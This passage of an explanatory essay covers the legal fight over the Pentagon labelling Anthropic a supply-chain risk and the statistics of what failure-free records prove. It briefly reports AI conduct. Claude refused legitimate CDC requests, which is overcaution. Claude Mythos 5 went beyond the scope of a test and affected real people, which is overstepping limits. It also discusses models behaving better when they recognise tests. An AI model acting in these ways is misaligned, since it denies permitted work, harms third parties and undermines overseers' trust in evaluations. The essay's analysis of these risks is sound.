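- A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

Lin examined two incidents that seem to overlap with the second and third reasons, and found little support for those reasons in either. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The record before Lin contained no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

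In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor that supported the department questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and before the designations, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

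The two courts could agree on these facts and still disagree about what they prove. The CDC's experience shows that Claude may decline a legitimate request without anyone at Anthropic intending harm. A commander has reason to worry about that, especially because Anthropic trains Claude to weigh principles against each other. This makes its refusals harder to predict than those of software with a fixed list of banned commands. But the CDC's experience is very little evidence of whether the company would sabotage a customer.

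Anthropic's ban on the two disputed uses also differed from Claude's built-in restrictions. Lin's order describes the ban as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. Claude's past refusals were therefore evidence about how it was trained, and the contract dispute was evidence about what Anthropic wanted.

### What Anthropic could do to a model already in use

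Michael's memo described a much more serious danger. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". If he was right, the department was relying on a company that had both a reason and an opportunity to interfere.

Anthropic answered in sworn statements, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or switch off a Claude model once the department has installed it. Updating the model means replacing it with a new version. The department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, and the department decides when to install it.

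The government then changed its case. On 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In its final arguments to Lin, the government said its concern was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

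That concession weakened the case against Anthropic in particular, but the danger remained. At the May hearing in Washington, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If testing cannot reveal everything a model might do, a buyer has to rely partly on the vendor's intentions and may reasonably prefer a vendor it trusts.

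Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The difficulty of inspecting a model undercuts trust in all of them. To single out Anthropic, the department needed a reason to think the company was more likely than others to exploit that difficulty. Lin found that the only reason left was a lack of trust, which the government attributed to Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and its statements in the press.

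### Open refusal and secret sabotage

Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was an open objection to some lawful military tasks. It is strong evidence that Claude would not perform those tasks, but weak evidence for another fear the department may have had. If 60% of vendors whose models would not perform such tasks would reject an "all lawful uses" term, compared with 5% of other vendors, the likelihood ratio for the first fear is 12.

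Sabotage is different, because a company that planned to alter a model secretly would have good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. If such companies are as likely as others to refuse openly, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the refusal is no evidence of sabotage. The government could answer that a company willing to risk a $200 million agreement for its principles is also more likely to act on them in secret. But even a ratio of 5 would raise the probability of sabotage only from one in 1,000 to about one in 200.

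Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, which suggests that the department mainly wanted fewer restrictions in the contract. A signature would have given it the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. By August, however, the government was telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, and a signature would not have prevented that.

Whether concern about the terms was enough depends partly on the statute. The defence statute lists sabotage and malicious functions, then adds "otherwise subvert". Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, which are unlike an open disagreement over a contract. The civilian statute has a similar list but ends with "otherwise manipulate".

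The department has a good argument based on the difference in wording. Congress wrote "any person" in the later law instead of "adversary", so it probably meant to reach suppliers that are not enemies, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". But the rest of the list suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind, and a very broad reading would also cover every AI company that trains its models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

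### Where the two rulings differ

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | Defence statute ("adversary") | Civilian statute ("any person") |
| **Evidence emphasised** | A four-page memo whose main technical claim the government had abandoned | Built-in restrictions, past refusals and a dispute over a military operation |
| **Deference** | Owed on national security, but the government still needs a stated basis for fearing sabotage | The president and the secretary decide how to balance the risks |
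| **Motive** | Punishment for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| **Chance to respond** | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Prompt notice and a later opportunity were enough |

Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ. The courts' disagreement over motive and process is harder to explain by the statutes, since the Constitution applies to both designations.

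The judges also disagreed about how far to defer to the department. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Leaving this to them is reasonable when the question is how much risk to accept in a war, because judges know less about military operations and do not answer to voters for the result.

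It is less persuasive when the question is whether a vendor can access a model that is already running. Engineers can answer that, and on the record before Lin, the department's first answer was wrong. In support of Anthropic, 149 former judges made the related argument that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief.

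The third judge on the Washington panel, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to the legal news service MLex (Whitford, 2026). Four judges have now ruled on the merits of a designation, two for the department and two against it.

### A contract term or a public quarrel

The government's best argument on motive is that Hegseth acted only when Anthropic rejected the term, though Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department was buying Claude. The government told Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly. It added that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements.

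Lin was not convinced, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years and no one in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern. Hegseth first raised a possible designation after the dispute had reached the press. When he announced it, he accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen.

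Lin concluded that officials were privately seeking a deal while publicly making an example of the company. Michael's friendly email of 4 March fits that account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that he still wanted the contract term and thought he was about to get it. Neither explanation fits well with his description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as an "unacceptable national security threat".

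The D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had acted because of the contract term, not because Anthropic supported regulating AI. That reasoning addresses only part of Lin's finding, which concerned the company's public criticism of the department's position. Each court may be right about part of the motive. Anthropic's refusal to accept the term probably explains why the department wanted another supplier, and the public quarrel helps explain why Hegseth told every military contractor to cut ties with the company.

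Lin also found the government's later conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using the model. But an agency can rely on a product without trusting its maker, particularly if nobody else sells anything as good. The department's larger difficulty is that both statutes make exclusion a last resort, and using a model under close control looks like a less intrusive measure.

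### Why the department did not simply stop buying

Nobody disputed that the department could choose another AI supplier, and Lin's orders never required it to use Claude. If the department had lost trust in Anthropic, it could have let the agreement lapse or used ordinary procurement powers to remove the product. On Hawley's account of distrust, the department would then have stopped relying on Anthropic without accusing it of anything.

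The government went much further. The extract in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* lists three additional measures: the ban across all agencies, the order to military contractors and the supply-chain label. Lin gives the example that the ban would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The order to contractors would have shut a company out of defence work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that order.

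The department's reply about contractors is stronger. The department buys many systems from companies that use other companies' software, so cancelling its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from their work. A designation also lets it exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

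While defending the defence-statute designation in court, the government also narrowed it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The department could forbid that separately. But this was a strange gap to leave if the department feared that Anthropic would hide vulnerabilities in military systems, because code written by a compromised model could contain them.

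The department's other reason for not using ordinary procedures was urgency. It relied on the civilian statute's exception for urgent cases, and the country was in an active military conflict. Anthropic objected that the department was demanding up to six more months of service from a supplier it considered too dangerous for its contractors. The department could consistently hold both positions if removing Claude at once would have disrupted operations, since an organisation can stop adding a product to new systems while it replaces the product in old ones. But the demand for continued service makes it harder to argue that there was no time to ask Anthropic how its technology worked.

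A few days' notice might have given Anthropic time to submit its unrebutted evidence about access to installed models, which would have corrected the memo's main technical error before Hegseth relied on it. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its opening brief that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The majority nevertheless found that the department had promptly told the company about the exclusion and its reasons, and had then given it a fair chance to object.

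### The effect on other customers and the request for a rehearing

The designations affected organisations that had no complaint about Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it, and one partner switched to another model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic, itself a party to the litigation, estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

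The September ruling gave contractors another reason to leave Anthropic. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Leaving for this reason would not be evidence of a fault in Claude. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

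On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

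The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The California ruling may not be final either; *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Unless the D.C. Circuit changes its decision, the civilian-statute designation will keep Claude out of the department's supply chain despite Anthropic's victory in California.

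## What a record without failures proves

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, government agencies had been using Claude for about two years, and nobody had shown that the company had interfered with it. This was a clean record, a period of use or testing in which nobody observed a failure. Such a record can nearly rule out some defects while leaving others as likely as before.

### The rule of three

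Suppose a tool fails with the same probability, p, every time someone uses it, and that one result doesn't affect the next. The probability of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so:

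p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate above about 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule when they hear of an operation with no complications so far. They recommend it for more than 30 cases. With ten cases, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

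After 10,000 uses of an AI tool without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could fail 300 times a day. Someone who made 20 requests a day would need more than 16 months to reach 10,000.

The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.03%, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the rate, so it doesn't mean that 300 failures a day are likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the bound can distort comparisons because it is pessimistic by design. For example, suppose a new tool has had no failures in 100 uses and an old one has had two. Comparing the new tool's bound of 3% with the old tool's observed rate of 2% would make the new tool look worse, even though it has the better record.

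### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after n successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial fails should be estimated as 1/(n + 2). After 10,000 uses without a failure, this is about 0.01%, or about 100 failures a day if the AI is used a million times a day.

Laplace's rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first use. This implies a 50% chance that the tool fails more than half the time and a 0.1% chance that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Hardly anyone believes this about a product that has passed its maker's tests, so the rule is too pessimistic for most products.

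The Jeffreys prior, another common way of expressing ignorance, puts more weight on very low and very high rates and implies about 50 failures a day instead of 100. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should therefore use what they know, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". A hospital that knows how 50 similar tools performed should start from that experience.

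Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, for someone with no prior information, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. By the same formula, it has a one in three chance of running for another 2,000.

They also applied Laplace's rule to a vendor's development methods. If all ten of the vendor's earlier products met their reliability targets, the rule gives the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of doing the same. They consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

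### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Safety engineers sometimes need failure rates far lower than normal testing can demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

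Some systems are easier to test. If a system handles one input a month in normal use, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years become 16 days. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and engineers usually cannot run it much faster than real time.

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, so it can collect answers quickly, but it still has to check whether they are right. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million answers takes about 3 million answers without a failure. A reviewer who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to check them. Automatic checks are faster, but they may miss the same mistakes that the model makes.

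Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only with another long run of the program.

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design systems so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, no one could assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protection as well. In a hospital, a tool that misses one emergency in 1,000 and a nurse who misses one in 100 would together miss one in 100,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but often they won't be. Littlewood and Strigini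 point out that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and an unusual patient could mislead both the tool and the nurse.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles self-driving cars would need to cover to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used the same equation as the rule of three, solved for n:

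n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
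|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The miles in the first row are a minimum because they assume no failures, and real cars do crash. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference.

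By the same arithmetic, a fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in only five months. But a company that runs 3,000 cars has usually started selling rides already, so the evidence about deaths would come too late to help it decide whether to start.

The table also shows that the length of the record needed depends heavily on the kind of failure. The fleet of 100 cars could show that it crashes no more often than human drivers after a month without a crash, but it would need 12.5 years without a death to show the same for deaths. If self-driving cars had half as many crashes as people, a regulator might guess, perhaps reasonably, that they also cause half as many deaths. That guess assumes that the crashes are equally severe, which a clean record on minor crashes cannot confirm.

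### What conservative Bayesian methods add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its miles. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had revisited the calculation argues that anyone developing a car would take precautions that justify some confidence in advance.

A normal Bayesian calculation can include that confidence, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. When there are few or no failures, small differences in those probabilities can change the answer a lot. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) instead ask the assessor for one limited claim, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". They then consider every set of probabilities that fits the claim and report the least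 favourable result.

In the least favourable case for this example, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous. The safer car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the more dangerous car has a 47% chance. The clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely from the safer car. This raises the odds that the car is the safer one from 9:1 to about 19:1, a probability of 95%.

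The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million, but those miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%. An assessor who was only 10% confident at the start would need 476 million. Anyone who uses this method to reduce testing needs good evidence for the starting figure, such as a thorough check of a separate emergency braking system.

The method also limits what a company can claim. However far the car drives, the record cannot show that it is more than 100 times safer than a human driver, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it.

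### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that uses are independent, that conditions don't change and that somebody would notice a failure. If any of these assumptions is false, 10,000 uses without a failure are weaker evidence than the calculations imply. The table applies the rule of three to a service with a million uses a day.

| The record of 10,000 uses | Uses that count | 95% bound | Failures a day at the bound |
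|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| Staff notice only one failure in ten | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| An update after 9,000 uses makes the earlier ones irrelevant | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Staff sent 100 different requests 100 times each, and the answers never vary | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |

Uses can also be related in less obvious ways than repetition. During the 2025 Claude faults, a conversation tended to stay on one server, so fifty good answers from the same conversation might have been little better evidence about the whole service than one.

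*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to this problem. It reports that a record with some failures can bring confidence in a self-driving car's safety limit close to certainty. A few scattered failures in a very long record can show how failures occur and that the tests can reveal them. If there are no failures, an assessor may be unable to tell whether the car is safe or the tests were all alike.

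A change of conditions rarely makes an old record worthless, but it can sharply reduce its value. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is moving to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, all the old miles count and the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor's 90% confidence in the design applied only to the first city.

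*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a similar calculation for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Assuming 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, a thousand winter scenarios (short driving situations) without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. This is a worst-case figure, so the old record may be worth more. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. When an AI provider updates its model, the system itself changes, and customers may not know how similar the new version is.

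Unnoticed failures make a record look cleaner than it is. Doctors may discover within days that a tool wrongly flagged a healthy patient's scan, but they may not learn for years that it missed a small tumour. Six months without a known miss is therefore very weak evidence that the tool missed nothing.

When a system intervenes, its intervention can also hide whether it was needed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. Salako and Muhammad also show that when logs don't distinguish false alarms from misses, even a deliberately cautious analysis can dangerously overstate the software's reliability.

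### Two defects and one clean record

Suppose a hospital for adults adopts an AI tool to summarise patients' records. Before anyone uses it, there is a 1% chance that the tool omits an allergy from one in every 1,000 summaries, and a separate 1% chance that it misreads the doses in children's records. The hospital then checks 10,000 summaries carefully and finds no mistakes.

If the tool had the allergy defect, the probability of a clean record would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%. Without the defect, a clean record would be certain if nothing else was wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.000045, which lowers the defect's probability from 1% to about 1 in 2 million.

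The probability of the dose defect stays at 1%. None of the 10,000 patients was a child, so the record would have been clean with or without the defect. The likelihood ratio is 1, and a million more adult patients would not change it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have a similar defect, which ordinary testing would never reveal.

Many defects lie in between. If a fault appears only with a drug that one patient in 10,000 takes, a defective tool would have a 37% chance of a clean record. A clean record would lower the probability of that fault from 1% to about 0.4%.

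A hospital that plans to open a children's ward should therefore test the tool on children's records first. If the defect would cause a mistake in half of them, five tests without a mistake would lower the defect's probability from 1% to about 0.03%. A million ordinary uses could not do that, but somebody has to notice that children are missing from the record before anyone can run the right tests. If the hospital will never treat children, the 1% probability hardly matters to it.

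### When silence is informative

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is sometimes wrong according to the philosopher Elliott Sober's analysis, which uses likelihoods. Finding no evidence of something is evidence that it is absent if finding none is more probable when the thing is absent than when it is present. Sober's main example is missing fossils. Failing to find a fossil of an intermediate species is some evidence that the species never existed, but very weak evidence if few of its members would have become fossils and scientists have dug in few places.

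The same test applies to incident reports. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hospital's tool is seriously defective, and that sound tools never cause a report. In a hospital where specialists review every alert, a defective tool would have a 90% chance of causing a report within a year. A year without one lowers the probability of a defect from 10% to about 1%. In a hospital that waits for busy staff to complain, a defective tool might have only a 10% chance of causing a report, so a year without one lowers the probability only to about 9%.

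Both hospitals can truthfully tell a regulator that they have had no reported incidents. Before counting that as evidence, the regulator should ask how each hospital would have found one. A hospital can test this by planting known errors and counting how many the staff report. If they report 45 out of 50, the lack of other reports is strong evidence that the tool rarely makes errors like the planted ones.

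### What a long, varied and well-monitored record does prove

A good record still matters. If a tool has handled 10,000 varied cases under careful review without a failure, a critic who says it probably fails in one case in 100 is almost certainly wrong. A tool with that failure rate would get through 10,000 cases without failing less than once in 10⁴³ attempts. Most of the failures that annoy users or waste staff time are common enough to show up in a record within weeks.

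A record without failures can also support a gradual expansion. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Flight tests before approval might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. At the start, regulators need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, rather than proof for the aircraft's whole lifetime. If those six months pass without failures, they support the next six with a larger fleet.

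Laplace's rule shows why it helps to expand an AI's use in small steps. After 1,000 uses without a failure, even the rule's pessimistic starting assumption gives a 91% chance that the next 100 will be free of failures, but only a 9% chance for the next 10,000. A hospital could therefore expand from one ward to two with more confidence than from one ward to the whole region.

A system with a long record of good service can still fail badly. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the US Bell telephone system's switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The record was good evidence about service on an ordinary day, but it did not rule out that outage.

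The same arithmetic applies to whatever would replace the tool. Suppose a hospital gives up a tool that has had no failures in 10,000 well-monitored uses because it might still fail once in 3,300. If the new manual procedure has had no mistakes in its first 100 uses, the hospital can rule out only a failure rate above 3%. It may have other good reasons to prefer the procedure, but the procedure's record is 100 times shorter than the tool's.

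## What evidence short of a violation can count against a system

A clean record supports trust only if a failure would probably have shown up in it. If people learn that a failure wouldn't have shown up, they lose a reason to trust the system, even though it has done nothing wrong and may be sound.

### Losing a reason to trust

The philosopher John Pollock used the word *defeater* for anything that spoils a reason for a belief. In *Justification and Defeat* he distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the original evidence supports it. Suppose you believe an object is red because it looks red, and then learn that it is under red lights, which can make things look red when they aren't. This is an undercutting defeater. You should no longer conclude that the object is red, but you have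 no reason to think it is some other colour, because red things look red under red lights too.

If a tool that summarises patients' records leaves out an allergy, that rebuts the belief that it is safe. Learning that the vendor tested it only on easy cases undercuts that belief by weakening the evidence for it, without showing that the tool is unsafe.

Undercutting evidence can change the odds a lot. Suppose that 20% of such tools are seriously defective, and that every sound tool passes the vendor's test but only 10% of defective ones do. A pass lowers the probability of a defect from 20% to 2.4%. The hospital then learns that 90% of defective tools would pass the test. The probability goes back up to 18%, although nobody has seen the tool make a mistake.

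If the discovery only weakens the test, the probability that the tool is defective can't rise above the original 20%. But vendors of defective tools are plausibly more likely to choose easy tests, because they have more to hide. In that case the discovery is also evidence of a defect, and if those vendors choose easy tests twice as often as others, the probability is 31%.

### A sepsis model meets a new disease

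In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model, made by the records company Epic, because it was sending spurious alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the alerts to *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital and what a fever was likely to indicate.

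A simple rule that sounds an alert for every fever shows how a model can get worse without changing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and 80% of them have a fever, as do 10% of the other 950. The rule gives 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so 30% are correct. Now suppose 400 of the 950 have COVID-19 and 70% of those 400 have a fever, while the rate among the other 550 stays at 10%. The same rule gives 335 false alerts, and only 11% of all its alerts are correct.

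The hospital had strong evidence against the model, partly because the evidence included actual errors as well as a reason to doubt the model's reliability. The hospital's AI committee knew that a new disease was affecting a sign of sepsis, and staff were seeing the false alerts that this should cause. Without those alerts, the new disease would have justified only a check, since it might have made little difference to the model's accuracy.

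The hospital may also have given up little. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the algorithm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. These data predate the pandemic, although the article connects the result with it. The model was apparently weak already, and the pandemic made a different weakness obvious.

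Most shifts are harder to spot than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues' examples include an update to a hospital's records software that changes how it defines a variable, and a hip-fracture model that turned out to rely on particular scanners and technicians. Replacing the scanners is a good reason to doubt that model, but a change to something it doesn't depend on, such as the hospital's beds, is not. When nobody knows what a model depends on, the hospital can run it for a while and record its output without showing it to clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for new clinical settings, and it would also work after a change in an existing one.

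### Unanswered questions about an air traffic tool

In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, introduced an AI tool called SMART in a limited form around Washington's three main airports. It combines 200 data streams to help specialists reduce delays and cancellations. In early October, more than two dozen House Democrats urged the FAA to pause the tool until officials answered questions about safety testing, implementation and oversight, according to *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026). On 13 October, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked Congress's auditors to investigate.

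Wilkinson reports no allegation that the tool had failed. The lawmakers feared that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". They also said that frontline workers had heard about it only days before the launch, or not at all. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised at the launch that a human would always manage the airspace. That promise doesn't settle the worry, because a human controller can rely on a false figure and make a bad decision.

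An unanswered question counts more against a tool when its owner could easily have answered it. Suppose half of the agencies that had tested a tool properly would publish convincing results within two weeks of being asked, compared with 5% of those that hadn't. Two weeks of silence is then 1.9 times as likely from an agency that hadn't tested properly. If 95% of the agencies that had tested properly would publish within six months, and still only 5% of the others, six months of silence is 19 times as likely from an agency that hadn't.

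In mid-October the lawmakers' questions were therefore a good reason to ask for the tests but weak evidence that SMART was unsafe. The letters add little to that evidence, since opposition politicians might also have objected to a well-tested tool. On the day SMART launched, one of them, Don Beyer, called for the FAA to suspend it. A conversation with the FAA's administrator eased some of his worries, though he still supported the later request for a pause. A good answer can completely remove this kind of doubt, but not the doubt caused by a known failure.

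### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers test advanced AI models by putting them in situations where they could misbehave. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

This possibility has complicated the response to a real violation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about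 whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Better training would benefit customers, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may disappear in real use.

The effect of test recognition depends heavily on how often a model recognises tests. Suppose a badly behaved model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. A particular model has a 10% chance of being this kind before testing, and it then completes 200 tests without misbehaving.

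| Share of tests a bad model recognises | Chance that a bad model passes all 200 | Probability that this model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| Half | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 37% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

Evidence that a model recognises some tests is therefore a weak reason to dismiss its results, because the other tests would probably still expose a bad model, but evidence that it recognises nearly all of them removes most of their value. This reasoning assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises every test for one behaviour, the developer has learned nothing about that behaviour from the 200 tests.

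In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought Claude Opus 4.6's recognition of tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The missed misbehaviour is the better evidence, because it shows that something did get past the tests. Anthropic later wrote that it did not believe another model, Mythos Preview, was capable enough of deception to invalidate its evidence. Outsiders would need to see how Anthropic measured those capabilities before giving much weight to its judgement of its own model.

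### Safeguards and evidence that outsiders cannot see

Buyers also rely on what a developer tells them about its safeguards. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August, it disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

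Anthropic overlooked for eleven months that its filters were inactive in some conversations. The model may still have refused every dangerous request, but anyone who had counted on the filters in those conversations lost that reason for confidence entirely. The gap is weaker evidence about Anthropic's other safeguards. Still, a company that overlooked one inactive safeguard for that long could overlook another, so it is reasonable to ask how Anthropic checks that the rest are running.

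Sometimes the evidence exists but the public can't see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying on Anthropic's word alone. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing it.

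### Safety cases and the thresholds inside them

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that conclusion into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, so people can see which claims a new discovery affects.

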